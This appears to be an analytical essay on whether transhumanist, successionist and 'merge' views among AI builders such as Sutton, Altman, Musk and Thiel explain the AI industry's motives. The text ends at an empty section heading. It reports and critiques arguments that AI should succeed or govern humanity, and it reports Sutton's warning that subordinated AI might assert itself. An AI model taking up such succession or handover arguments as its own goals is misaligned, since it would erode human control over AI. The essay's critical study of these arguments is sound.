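# Transhumanist and "Digital God" Views Among AI Developers, and Whether They Explain the Industry's Motives

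## What is claimed about AI builders, and where the ideas came from

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond the limits of human biology, such as ageing, death and unaided intelligence. It has overlapped with artificial intelligence research for decades, because many transhumanists expect superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, to be the decisive tool for doing this. Critics on the left and the right now argue that this overlap explains the AI industry's motives. They say the people building advanced AI want to create a successor to humanity, or a kind of god, and hope to join it.

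Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, made the charge at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington in September 2025. He said AI would bring its builders "ungodly sums of money", but money did not seem to explain "the religious fervor of AI's loudest advocates". He said the real reason was that many of them "quietly believe" AI will reinvent human existence, until people no longer have bodies and "live infinitely in the cloud". Geoff Shullenberger (2026) wrote in *Silicon Valley has embraced a strange new faith*, a Washington Post opinion piece, that the founders of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI share a commitment to "the millenarian pursuit of quasi-divine superintelligence".

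The title of essayist Rebecca Solnit's *Yes They Want to Kill Us* (2026) goes further still, and the subtitle sets "the worshippers of machines" against human beings. She opens with Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His testimony is serious, but it is about fear and recklessness, not a wish to kill people.

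### Four views under one accusation

The accusation conflates at least four views. One is successionism, the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace humanity. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) quotes a strong definition by the Vox journalist Sigal Samuel: successionists see AI as "our rightful heir", think it wrong to hold AI down or even align it with human values, and would give it the world even if humanity went extinct. Torres dislikes the word "successionism" because it hides other routes to the same end. In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) reports overhearing a milder form from people in San Francisco, who said it would be acceptable for humans to disappear if something better took their place.

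The view of AI as a deity is harder to define, because people use the phrase "digital god" in different ways. A speaker may mean worship, or may only be describing enormous power, selling a product or mocking the people who sell it. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, for example, James O'Sullivan (2025) criticizes tech "prophets" who present God-like AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep it safe. His criticism is about authority and salesmanship, and it would hold even if none of them worshipped AI.

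Merging means joining human minds with machines. The usual proposals are brain implants and mind uploading, which would copy the workings of a brain into software. Some critics also include a slower process in which people come to depend on AI for more and more of their thinking. *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026) uses the word in this sense, describing AI that "insinuates itself into every corner of our lives". This broader meaning includes millions of users who never wanted to merge with machines.

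Finally, handover is a future in which people survive but give lasting control over society to AI. Teslo calls support for it "handoverism" and describes its beneficiaries as people kept in comfort in a civilisation they no longer direct. Her main example is the blogger Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's, provided people were first satisfied that it was fully aligned. Under his position, humanity is meant to survive and do well.

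Some people hold one of these views and reject related ones. The investor Peter Thiel, for example, wants radical transformation and human survival but does not want uploading. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) recounts an exchange in which the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat told Thiel that many people deep in AI see it as a route either to a successor species or to a merger of mind and machine. Douthat then asked whether the human race should survive. Thiel hesitated long enough for Douthat to remark on it, then said yes. He added that he wanted people to be able to "change your whole body", and that he did not want to become a program: "I'd rather have my body."

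Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, combines these ideas differently. Altman has argued that people must merge with machines to survive superintelligence, and signed up with Nectome, a startup that offered to preserve brains for later uploading. Torres, a severe critic, still does not count Altman as a successionist. Altman also seems not to favour handover. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Madison Mills, 2026) quotes Altman as saying in November 2026, "I want people to have the agency over the future."

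Torres argues that coexistence would end in replacement. Someone may sincerely want enhanced "posthumans" to live alongside ordinary people, but ordinary people would be useless to the posthumans and would use up resources they wanted, so ordinary people would soon die out. Torres may be right, but this is a prediction about what would follow from the wish, and a person who hopes to live on as software doesn't necessarily want everyone else to die. The distinction between wanting coexistence and wanting replacement therefore still matters when describing what builders believe.

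### What each claim would need

Critics also make claims of very different strength, often within a paragraph of each other. The existence claim is that some people who build AI hold these views. One authentic statement from such a person, read in context, is enough to prove it. The roboticist Hans Moravec made one in the 1980s, so this claim needs little discussion.

Showing that such views are common among AI builders would require a count, but most people who argue about it offer impressions. Torres calls the creation of AI successors "wildly popular within Silicon Valley". Hawley speaks of "untold numbers" of transhumanists in the tech class. A writer in The American Conservative replied to him that transhumanism is "a fringe notion" that looms larger in conservative minds than in reality. Teslo, after three weeks in San Francisco, thought successionism uncommon and handoverism "alarmingly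 common". These observers disagree less than they seem to, since they are estimating different things. A useful survey would have to sample people who actually build AI and ask about each view separately.

The leadership claim is that the people who direct the leading companies hold these views. To support it, a critic needs those people's own words, preferably over several years and to more than one audience. Staff opinions are not enough, because employees disagree with their chief executives about many things. Nobody disputes that Anthropic and OpenAI are trying to build extremely capable systems, but pursuing superintelligence doesn't by itself show that their leaders hold these views. Shullenberger's sentence depends on the words "millenarian" and "quasi-divine", which are his own rather than the leaders'.

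The motive claim is that these views are a main reason the companies build advanced AI. This is by far the hardest claim to establish, because a belief can be sincere and still make no difference to what a company does. Good evidence would be documents written when the decisions were made, or decisions that served the belief and cost the company money. It would also help to compare companies. If those whose leaders have no interest in transcendence race just as hard as those whose leaders talk about it often, the belief is not needed to explain the race.

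Hawley argues that because money does not account for the fervour, ideology must. But fervour is a way of talking, and rivalry, scientific ambition or the need to raise a lot of capital could also produce it. A writer for The Conversation makes the claim more bluntly, saying that AI as capable as people would let its makers take on "the God-like role" of designing human evolution, and "that is why" OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic are racing to build it. The writer then observes that these companies "have a lot to gain" if the public thinks they are about to engineer a divine power. That gain is an ordinary commercial reason for the kind of talk on which the writer's claim about motives relies.

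Hawley also has a fallback claim, that AI "is fulfilling transhumanist goals whatever its boosters may believe". This claim is about AI's effects, chiefly on jobs and on who holds power. It could be true even if no executive in the industry were a transhumanist, so evidence about anyone's beliefs neither supports nor weakens it.

### Predicting an outcome and wanting it

Much of the quoted evidence consists of predictions. In 1951, Alan Turing predicted, without expressing a wish for it, that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Luke Muehlhauser, 2012) includes the passage in a timeline of early ideas.

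Some people in the industry accept an outcome they would not choose. Teslo begins her essay with an employee of a large AI laboratory who expects a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. "It's not my preferred outcome," he told her, but he saw no other option once superintelligence arrives, and thought it much better than everyone dying. Critics could fairly quote him as proof that people inside the laboratories foresee the end of human self-government and carry on working, but not as proof that he wants it. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, told Mills much the same about people who work on AI safety and expect a handover: "People don't always think it's good. Some people do."

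Predicting an outcome, wanting it, and working to bring it about are different things, and Moravec did all three. In *Superhumanism*, a profile from the mid-1990s, Charles Platt reported that Moravec predicted robots would make humans extinct in their present form, regarded this as the best thing people could hope for, and was laying the groundwork in his own laboratory. He was designing a household robot that could find its way around a cluttered room. Someone who wanted only to sell cleaning machines would have built the same thing, so an observer could not have identified Moravec's motive from the work alone.

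Elon Musk is hard to place on this scale, even though he is a very public person. For more than a decade, Mills reports, he has predicted that people living with superintelligence will be "like pet Labradors", and he has backed brain-machine technology meant to preserve a human advantage. He seemed to be working against the outcome he predicted. Then on 5 October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a larger system and has nothing left to do once that system is running. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who reads the post as readiness to replace humans with machines. Teslo reads it more cautiously, as a sign that Musk has "made peace with this possibility". The post is consistent with both readings, since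 Musk did not say what should become of the bootloader afterwards.

### Where the ideas came from

The argument that machines will improve themselves beyond human reach goes back to I. J. Good, a British mathematician. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, foresaw an "explosion" once a machine was good enough to design a better one. He thought the result might be a utopia or "the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". Good (1962) added that there should eventually be only one such "oracle", under United Nations control, because rival machines might come into conflict.

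The best-known version is in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concludes that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control. The proviso appears in a book extract on Gizmodo but is missing from organism.earth's online collection, *All quotes from Irving John Good's*.

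Good also wrote that human survival depended on building the machine early, and that man would probably "construct the deus ex machina in his own image". People were therefore joking about the machine in religious terms from the start, though Good himself wanted it to answer to the United Nations.

Moravec, at Carnegie Mellon University, dropped most of the insistence on control, at least in the long run. His book *Mind Children* (1988) describes a world in which humanity has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec's*). He argued from evolution that humans inherit both genes and culture, and that machines hold more and more of the culture. Once machines can maintain, copy and improve themselves, culture can go on evolving without human bodies, and "our DNA will find itself out of a job". Moravec insisted that this was "not oblivion".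 The machines would be humanity's children, and individual people might join them through surgery in which a robot simulated the brain layer by layer until the skull was empty and the mind was running on a computer.

He based his dates for all this on the growth of computing power. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) compared the best robots of the day to simple invertebrates and thought that a thousandfold increase in computer power would give them the senses and movement of reptiles. He told Platt that by about 2040 robots would do every job at least as well as people. Robot-run corporations would obey laws written by humans, and a tax on them would let everybody retire at birth. Moravec called the design of those machines and laws the most important thing humanity would ever do. But in space, a bankrupt company might leave its robots unsupervised and evolving into "superintelligent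 wildlife". These ideas met hostility from the start, including from within computer science. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, thought the book as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, and the mathematician Roger Penrose called some of its ideas "horrific".

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, adopted Moravec's phrase but changed the emphasis. *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (Minsky, 1994) predicts that doctors, who already replace some worn-out organs, will in time replace them all. Brains are harder because the patient would lose his identity in a transplant, but engineers could attach accessories through millions of tiny electrodes in the bundle of nerves that joins the brain's two halves, and eventually replace the whole brain with artificial parts. Minsky describes this as "making ourselves into machines", and therefore sees little sense in asking whether machines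 would replace us, as though there were an "us" and a "them". He concludes that robots will inherit the Earth, "but they will be our children".

This deliberately blurs the line between merging and succession, which makes Minsky hard to classify. Humans are replaced if the heirs are new minds built from scratch, which Minsky also discusses designing to order, but not if the heirs are altered humans. It can also be unclear whether Minsky meant what he said. In *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"*, the journalist John Horgan recalls that when he was preparing to interview Minsky in 1993, a former associate warned him that Minsky enjoyed outrageous remarks: "Ask him if he means it". The warning applies less to Minsky's essay, which is a considered piece of writing, than it would to a quip.

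Minsky also informally polled several audiences about his ideas, and at least three quarters of the people seemed to feel that human lives were already long enough. Most of his scientist friends disagreed and said they could use many centuries. This is very weak survey evidence (he gives no numbers for the friends), but it is an early sign of a gap in outlook between technical people and the public.

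Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who later became a director of engineering at Google, brought the idea that humans will merge with machines to a mass readership and set a date for it, in books that include *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). According to *Silicon Valley's Quest to Build God and Control Humanity*, a hostile account in The Nation, he expects that by 2045 people will cure disease, become immortal and "merge with—or be supplanted by" superintelligent machines. Kurzweil has been relaxed about the comparison with religion. He wrote to the author Meghan O'Gieblyn that transhumanist and Christian metaphors for things like resurrection have an "essential equivalence".

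In the 1990s, enthusiasts, including an especially optimistic branch of transhumanists called extropians, also argued over these ideas on email lists. Extropianism is the first E in TESCREAL, a label that Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined for a family of ideologies they see behind the pursuit of advanced AI.

### From the early circles to the first laboratories

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, is the person who best connects this world with the companies. Shullenberger notes that Yudkowsky, as a teenager, declared the pursuit of superintelligence "the Interim Meaning of Life". He later inspired many of the people who now build AI, and then turned radically against it.

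Yudkowsky hosted an annual conference on AI that Thiel paid for. Demis Hassabis met Thiel there and secured his backing for DeepMind, according to LittleSis, a database of connections among powerful people. Yudkowsky's organisation, the Singularity Institute, gave Hassabis's co-founder Shane Legg a $10,000 prize for his 2008 doctorate, according to Wikipedia's article *Shane Legg*. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who worried about the dangers of AI, also invested in DeepMind, though accounts sometimes overstate his role. In an online discussion, *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he pointed out that he had missed the first round and that his fund ended up with about 1% of the company.

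These links are real, but they are weak evidence of why anyone founded DeepMind. An entrepreneur who finds an investor at a conference may have gone there to raise money. The institute at the center of the network aimed to reduce the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion, according to Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. It was not, by then, promoting a machine god. People could have been drawn to it by hope, dread or both.

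According to Teslo, Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, first took an interest in AI as a way to fight the successionism of Google co-founder Larry Page. If that is right, a successionist view helped create a leading AI laboratory because it alarmed Musk, who rejected it.

After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders' wishes could differ from the company's reasons for paying for their work. Motives can also differ across what critics call "the industry", which includes chief executives, research staff, investors and some of the largest corporations in the world. The Nation's critic describes the investor Marc Andreessen as looking forward to AI tutors and assistants and wanting America to beat China. He plainly has a stake in the business, and he has little of Kurzweil's interest in transcendence. Executives are split as well. Amanda Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against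 handing human control over to AI* that Alexandr Wang of Meta publicly rejected a "handover" of society to AI in November 2026, and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whom some took to be the target, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will. An engineer at any of these firms may have joined for the salary or out of interest in the mathematics.

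## Published arguments for AI successors and for merging with machines

Several people who build AI have said publicly what they expect to happen to humanity, and a few have said what they want to happen. The most prominent are Richard Sutton, an academic who recently started a company, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run leading AI companies. Most of the other published arguments come from people who invest in AI or write about it. Each argument needs to be tested separately, because an argument for welcoming successors can be a poor argument for merging with machines, and some authors shift between the two.

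### Sutton on why succession is inevitable

Sutton won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and helped pioneer reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. He has taught at the University of Alberta since 2003. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he discusses Oak Lab, the company he founded with a former student to build agents that never stop learning from experience. He therefore builds AI but doesn't direct a frontier laboratory, and he thinks the large language models those laboratories sell amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence.

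Sutton gave four premises when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him about AI succession in the interview *Richard Sutton*. First, no government or organisation gives humanity a unified point of view, so there is no consensus about how to run the world. Second, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works. Third, they won't stop at the human level. Fourth, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power over time. He concludes that succession "to digital intelligence or augmented humans" is inevitable.

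Sutton's conclusion allows for two different outcomes. Augmented humans could inherit the world, in which case humanity would have changed itself, much as Minsky imagined, or separate digital minds could take humanity's place. His premises don't favour either outcome, so a critic who quotes him as forecasting replacement leaves out the other possibility.

Patel accepted all four premises, but at least two are open to dispute. States have restricted some weapons by treaty despite their many disagreements, so a lack of consensus isn't enough. Sutton needs the stronger claim that no group of states could hold AI back for long. The link between intelligence and power is also looser than he suggests. It holds well between humans and other animals, but the cleverest people seldom rule human societies, because property, law and numbers matter too. A superintelligence might be so far ahead of people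 that it could overcome all of these, but "over time" sets no deadline. *Experience beats knowledge*, an NUS News report of a talk in Singapore, says Sutton expects superintelligent agents to be several decades away.

The fact that something is inevitable is also no reason to welcome it. Death is inevitable, but few people see that as a reason to hasten it. Sutton gives a separate reason to welcome AI successors, asking listeners to "take the point of view of the universe". In his account, dust formed stars, stars made planets, and planets gave rise to life. Living things are replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work. People are now making designed minds, which can design further minds, and Sutton thinks "we should be proud" of starting this stage.

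A stage is not better just because it comes later. Sutton admires this stage mainly because, he says, people understand what they design, whereas parents produce intelligent children without knowing how intelligence works. That is an odd claim about present-day AI. Altman wrote in 2017 that no single person still understood the algorithms behind social media and search, and Patel objected to Sutton that power was passing very quickly to "entities we don't fully understand".

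Sutton also said that people can choose whether to see AIs as their offspring or to be horrified by them. Patel answered that kinship would not settle the matter, because the Nazis were human and anyone who expected the next generation to be Nazis would worry about handing power to them. Sutton replied that most people have never had any say over atom bombs or governments, and that he thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad". He also said that humans should avoid feeling that being here first entitles them to control the future. When Patel proposed giving AIs good values, as parents try to do with children, Sutton asked whether any values were universal. He then said that change should be voluntary, which he called "a very important point".

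The point is important but hard to reconcile with the rest of Sutton's position. If succession will happen because nobody can coordinate to prevent it, it will also happen to the people who would have refused it. He could mean that each person should be free to decide about implants or uploading, but nobody can individually opt out of a world where AIs hold most of the power.

Sutton also argues from the interests of the machines themselves. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued that treating powerful AI systems as mere slaves would be unethical, and he warned that systems kept in an inferior position might eventually assert themselves as "successors". The warning is about prudence and would apply even to machines that feel nothing. The ethical objection holds only if the machines have interests that a master could harm, and intelligence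 alone may not give them any. If they do have such interests, people would owe decent treatment to the systems that exist, but would not be obliged to create more of them or let them run the world. A defender of Sutton could say that keeping a superior mind under orders forever is wrong in itself, but that is at least as good a reason not to build one.

Sutton has for years both predicted AI succession and wanted it. At a 2022 conference he urged Alberta to pursue an understanding of intelligence good enough to "create (or become)" beings of greater intelligence, according to Amii's *Richard Sutton keynote AI Week 2022*. The Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports that he presented the same four premises in Shanghai. In *The future of AI*, a talk in Los Angeles, Sutton (2026) again described AI as the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe, to be met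 with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly, but in Singapore he spoke of an "unalloyed good". In the Los Angeles talk he also opposed "centralized control based on fear/safety" and asked for decentralized cooperation instead, so a government that agreed with him would regulate AI less.

### Succession as a duty or a purpose

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, treats succession as a goal. In *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, a podcast episode with Sutton as the guest, Faggella explains that he asks policymakers and AI researchers on his podcast what comes "after man" and how to define and create a "worthy successor". In June 2025 he hosted a symposium on the theme in a San Francisco mansion, which Torres says was titled "Worthy Successor: AI and the Future After Humankind". Because the successor has to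 be worthy, someone who holds this view could oppose most of the AI systems that companies are likely to build.

In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, David Shapiro (2026) says he used to believe in machines replacing people. According to Shapiro, Faggella thinks people have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside, for the sake of "potentia", which Shapiro takes to mean roughly the spark of life. Shapiro accepts that machines will surpass people at nearly everything that matters, because no law of physics makes the human form the best possible. But he denies that machines will replace people just because they could, or that they should.

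He objects to the "should" on the grounds that Faggella has to assume humanity is inferior, unworthy and irredeemable, which no one has the authority to say. But Faggella doesn't need that assumption. A person can think humans valuable and a successor more valuable still, as parents often hope their children will outdo them. The weaker part of Faggella's view is that humanity should step aside. A greater mind could exist without lesser ones disappearing, unless they compete for the same resources, in which case the supposed duty is to yield to a competitor.

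Shapiro's objection to the "will" is financial. He argues that people want to go on existing, so nobody will pay for their own replacement: "No AI God will get investors." He acknowledges that people might delegate one task after another to machines until little was left for humans to decide, but replies only that he isn't convinced. Yet investors can fund a long series of useful products without any of them wanting the combined result.

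The essayist Ginevra Davis makes a more elaborate case in Arena's *The Silicon Man*, which proposes that building superintelligence could be the meaning of human life. She starts from the idea that a thing can have a purpose without having been designed. A finch's curved beak, for example, is for cracking nuts because that is why such beaks exist and what finches use them for. Davis reasons that if superintelligence turns out to be the most consequential thing humans ever make, then making it is their purpose in the same sense.

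Davis sees that this is not enough. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined people learning that aliens had bred them for food. They would know their purpose but would not accept it as the meaning of their lives. She therefore adds that a real meaning must be cosmic in scale, connect with ordinary lives and be good. She argues that superintelligence would be cosmic enough, because even people who expect it to kill everyone expect it to spread through space. It would connect with ordinary lives because companies train AI on human writing, so a future mind would carry small traces of nearly everyone who has posted on the internet. She calls the claim that it would be good the "most tenuous" of the three.

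Davis also explains why humans had to come first. A digital mind could copy itself, test a change on each copy and keep only the improvements, which no one can safely do with a brain. But in Davis's account, humans meet an evolutionary "need", because natural selection cannot arrange billions of transistors in perfect rows. It can work on carbon compounds, which form and break apart easily, and so it could produce analog creatures that were eventually clever enough to build digital ones.

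Her comparison with the finch fails. Nut-cracking explains the finch's curved beak because finches with curved beaks cracked more nuts and left more offspring, but none of our ancestors left more offspring by building superintelligence. If humans do build it, that will be a by-product of an intelligence that evolved for other reasons, so it can't explain why humans exist. Davis may still be right that it would be the most important thing humans ever did.

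Davis argues that the importance of anything that truly matters is part of the universe, so silicon minds should be able to discover it. If nothing truly matters, she argues, a universe full of paperclips is no loss. But a mind could discover what is good and not care, as many people do. Things may also matter because people care about them, in which case an AI could destroy something valuable even though there was no cosmic fact for it to discover. Davis grants that superintelligent AIs might wreck civilisation out of indifference, much as builders raze ant colonies.

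She attributes Eliezer Yudkowsky's reversal on superintelligence to a change of mind on this question. In 1996, when he was 17, he wanted superintelligence because he thought it had a better chance than any human of discovering "the true moral right" and acting on it. By about 2005, by her account, he no longer believed such a truth existed, so he expected an AI to carry out whatever task people gave it, so competently that the result would be disastrous.

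Teslo is a bit harsh in treating Davis's essay as the best account of the impulse to welcome humanity's end. Davis assumes a future in which only AI remains, asks whether human life would have been meaningful, and admits she doesn't know what will happen. But she does endorse creating superintelligence despite that uncertainty, calling it humanity's "greatest act of trust, and hope". Her essay is good evidence that the technology press publishes this opinion, but not of what any laboratory intends.

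### Altman on merging as a defence

Altman has written more directly about these ideas than most heads of frontier AI labs. In *The Merge*, a short essay from 2017, when he was already working on OpenAI, he argues that people are merging with machines and need to make the merger succeed.

He argues that the merge has already begun, because people take direction from their phones, their feeds determine how they feel, and they improve the algorithms that influence them. He thinks this "probably cannot be stopped", since scientific advances eventually happen if physics allows them, and that superhuman AI will arrive unless humanity destroys itself first. He expects humans and AI to come into conflict if both want to be the dominant species. To avoid this, he wants them to become "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else", and so he calls a merge "probably our best-case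 scenario". Otherwise, he writes, humans may be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence and then fade into an evolutionary tree ...". He ends by calling for worldwide coordination.

Altman changes what he means by "merge". He says that it could involve electrodes in the brain, or that "we could all just become really close friends with a chatbot". It is plausible that a merge in the looser sense has started, but it would not prevent a conflict between species, because a person can depend heavily on a chatbot whose interests, or whose owner's interests, differ from their own. Only a much closer union could make people and machines a single team, and people's habit of checking their phones is not evidence that such a union is coming.

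The blogger Hudson (2017), in *We're not in the merge*, noticed another gap in Altman's argument, which assumes the machines will want to bring us along. Even if they did, merging might not protect anyone for long. Waiting for a biological brain would make a hybrid think more slowly than a pure machine, so the competition Altman fears would favour hybrids with less and less human in them. Merging works as a defence only if something else also restrains the pure machines, and with such a restraint people might not need to merge.

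Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* makes a more modest version of the argument. It argues that humans will struggle to keep their "collective grasp on the world" unless the fusion of people and machines accelerates. The goal is for people to understand what is going on, and a tool that improved their understanding would help somewhat even if machines stayed far ahead.

Uploading raises a separate problem, since the copy might not be the same person. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, by Torres, cites the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who regards uploading as an expensive form of suicide. Torres adds that computers could run two copies of the same mind, one in France and one in China, and that it makes no sense for a single self to be in both places at once. This objection is serious for anyone who hopes to escape death, but weaker for someone who mainly wants their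 memories and projects to carry on, and it doesn't apply to an implant in a living brain. Torres also asks who would own the computers and whom the owners would let in. Altman's essay uses "we" to mean all of humanity but has no plan for including everyone.

*The Merge* is mostly a forecast, motivated by fear. Altman had already explained why people should be afraid of machine intelligence in posts written before the founding of OpenAI, which are reproduced in *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2*. But in 2016 he told The New Yorker that the "full-on-crazy version" of the merge was uploading brains to the cloud, and added, "I'd love that." That remark is better evidence of transhumanism than anything in *The Merge*.

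It is less clear whether Altman has changed his mind. TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon* quotes him in 2025 as still writing that "the merge happens slowly". Then on 1 May 2026 he posted that OpenAI wanted to build "tools to augment and elevate people" and "not entities to replace them". Torres thinks Altman was trying to calm public fears about layoffs, and contrasts the post with his earlier writing. But Altman had never recommended replacement, which he presented in 2017 as the fate to avoid, and hoping to augment people is consistent with hoping to merge them with machines. His description of AI did change, from a rival species with ambitions of its own in 2017 to a set of tools by 2026. As a chief executive with products to sell, he has an obvious reason to prefer the second description, whatever he believes.

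Dario Amodei of Anthropic has been more guarded. In passages that Torres quotes from his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that rapid medical progress could greatly lengthen life and might make it possible to raise human intelligence or "radically modify human biology". He also says that uploaded minds "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations", but notes that they carry risks. These passages are somewhat hopeful forecasts about transforming people, and they do not call for AI successors.

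### Musk's bootloader posts

Musk is the other head of a major AI company who has returned to the subject over many years, and his view has visibly shifted. On 3 August 2014 he tweeted that he hoped humans were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", and that this was unfortunately becoming more probable. That was plainly a fear. According to Davis, Demis Hassabis had shaken him two years earlier by pointing out that a hostile superintelligence could follow people to Mars, where Musk planned to keep humanity safe. (Teslo traces his interest in AI to his quarrel with Larry Page instead. Both may have played a part.)

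Musk later used the phrase as a plain description in an interview, saying "We are the biological bootloader for AI, effectively," and called merging with AI the best-case scenario, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Elon Musk's*. His view of merging is close to Altman's, and he also founded Neuralink, a brain-implant company. On 2 April 2025 he wrote that "it increasingly appears that humanity is a biological bootloader for digital superintelligence", without the hope or the "unfortunately" of his original statement. Davis took this as a sign that Musk had given up after a decade of trying to reconcile superintelligence with a human future, though she also heard some awe in it.

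Musk went further in his post of 5 October 2026, because calling the spread of superintelligence "a great success condition" is a value judgement. He was replying to a user called ALX, who had posted about how early Musk began to speak of superintelligence, and nobody in the exchange had asked him whether people should survive. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reported that he had recast his old warning while keeping his concerns about AI safety.

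Others soon interpreted Musk's bootloader post. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller said that Musk's "endgame is finally clear". Five days after the post, Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that Musk had claimed "we are building a successor species", as Torres records. The phrase "successor species" is Ball's, and he works for a competitor of Musk's, but his reading is reasonable because a bootloader hands over to something else. Yet in other posts Musk has described an AI that would want humans to flourish. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Wants to Turn AI Into a Cosmic Religion* quotes his prediction that an AI which thinks far enough ahead "will care about increasing the birth rate and extending humanity to the stars".

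The posts show him moving from dread to acceptance and then to a kind of approval, but they don't show him wanting human extinction. He may picture people travelling to the stars alongside the machines, or he may no longer mind much whether they do. His single-sentence posts, written for millions of readers, leave a lot of room for either view, which is a good reason to give them less weight than a page of Sutton's or Altman's argument.

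### Thiel's hesitation and other clipped quotations

Quotations from Peter Thiel's June 2025 exchange with Ross Douthat can mislead if they stop before Thiel says yes. When Douthat asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure, Thiel began a sentence twice without finishing it, then said that there were many questions implicit in this one. He said yes only after Douthat asked more simply whether the human race should survive.

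Thiel hesitated over whether he wants the human race to endure, then said "Yes". Quoting only the hesitation makes him seem unable to say whether he wants people to exist, while stopping at "Yes" makes him seem to hold the ordinary view, which he doesn't. He went straight on to say that changing one's clothes or sex organs did not go far enough, because "we want more transformation than that", including a change of heart, mind and whole body. He wants people to become immortal and very different from what they are now, and he could sincerely have been unsure whether that counts as the human race enduring, which would explain his hesitation.

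In this exchange, Thiel expresses a wish for transhumanism. He is an investor who helped to fund DeepMind, and he does not run a laboratory. Torres prints the exchange in full and in order, and acknowledges that Thiel does not seem to favour replacing humans with separate AIs. Torres then concludes that Thiel and those who think like him seem to want a new species that would rule the world. In the quoted passages, Thiel talks about changing people's bodies and says nothing about anyone ruling anyone else.

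At the end of *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, Torres writes that by Altman's own account most people will be enslaved and then eliminated, and that this is his "best-case scenario". Altman used those words for a merge in which everyone cares about everyone else's well-being, which he was describing as a way to avoid the conflict. Torres argues elsewhere in the article that a merge would in practice leave most people behind to die, but that is Torres's forecast, and Altman never called it the best case.

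Torres treats Amodei in a similar way. After quoting Amodei's remark that uploads might someday help humanity but would carry risks, Torres explains that people will need to overcome the risks "because transcendence is the ultimate end-goal". That goal does not appear in Amodei's passage. Torres's collection of quotations is still useful, since most of them are accurate and several are damning on their own, but readers should check the original before relying on Torres's explanation of a quotation.

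### From published views to the industry's motives

Published writing is enough to prove that some AI developers would welcome AI successors. Sutton alone is enough to show this, because he builds AI and has argued for years, including to audiences in North America and Asia, that people should welcome succession. There is less evidence about the people who run frontier laboratories, and most of it concerns other views. Altman wanted to merge with machines, at least until recently, and Amodei takes uploading seriously. Among these leaders, only Musk has written anything that reads naturally as approval of a successor, and that was a single ambiguous sentence.

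These texts are a poor basis for estimating how many AI builders agree with them. People who publish on the fate of humanity are those who find the subject interesting, and an engineer who sees AI as better office software has no reason to write an essay about it. This makes such views look more common than they are. There is also a bias in the other direction, because an employee who would be content to see humanity replaced would face objections from colleagues, customers and regulators, and so has good reason to keep quiet. The texts can't show which effect is larger.

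The writings are even weaker evidence of motive. Musk helped found OpenAI when he dreaded superintelligence, started another AI company while still warning about it, and remains in the business now that he calls its spread a success. He kept working on AI even as his opinion of the outcome changed a great deal, which suggests that something else, possibly safety, rivalry or money, explains at least part of the work.

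Sutton has been unusually frank about his own motives. He took up his post in Alberta while he had cancer and expected to die, and he has since wondered why he kept doing research when he seemed to have only months left. He told Sequoia's interviewers that the answer to such questions is almost always habit or vanity, a saying he thinks comes from Benjamin Franklin, and that in his case it was probably habit.

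## Religious language in public talk about AI

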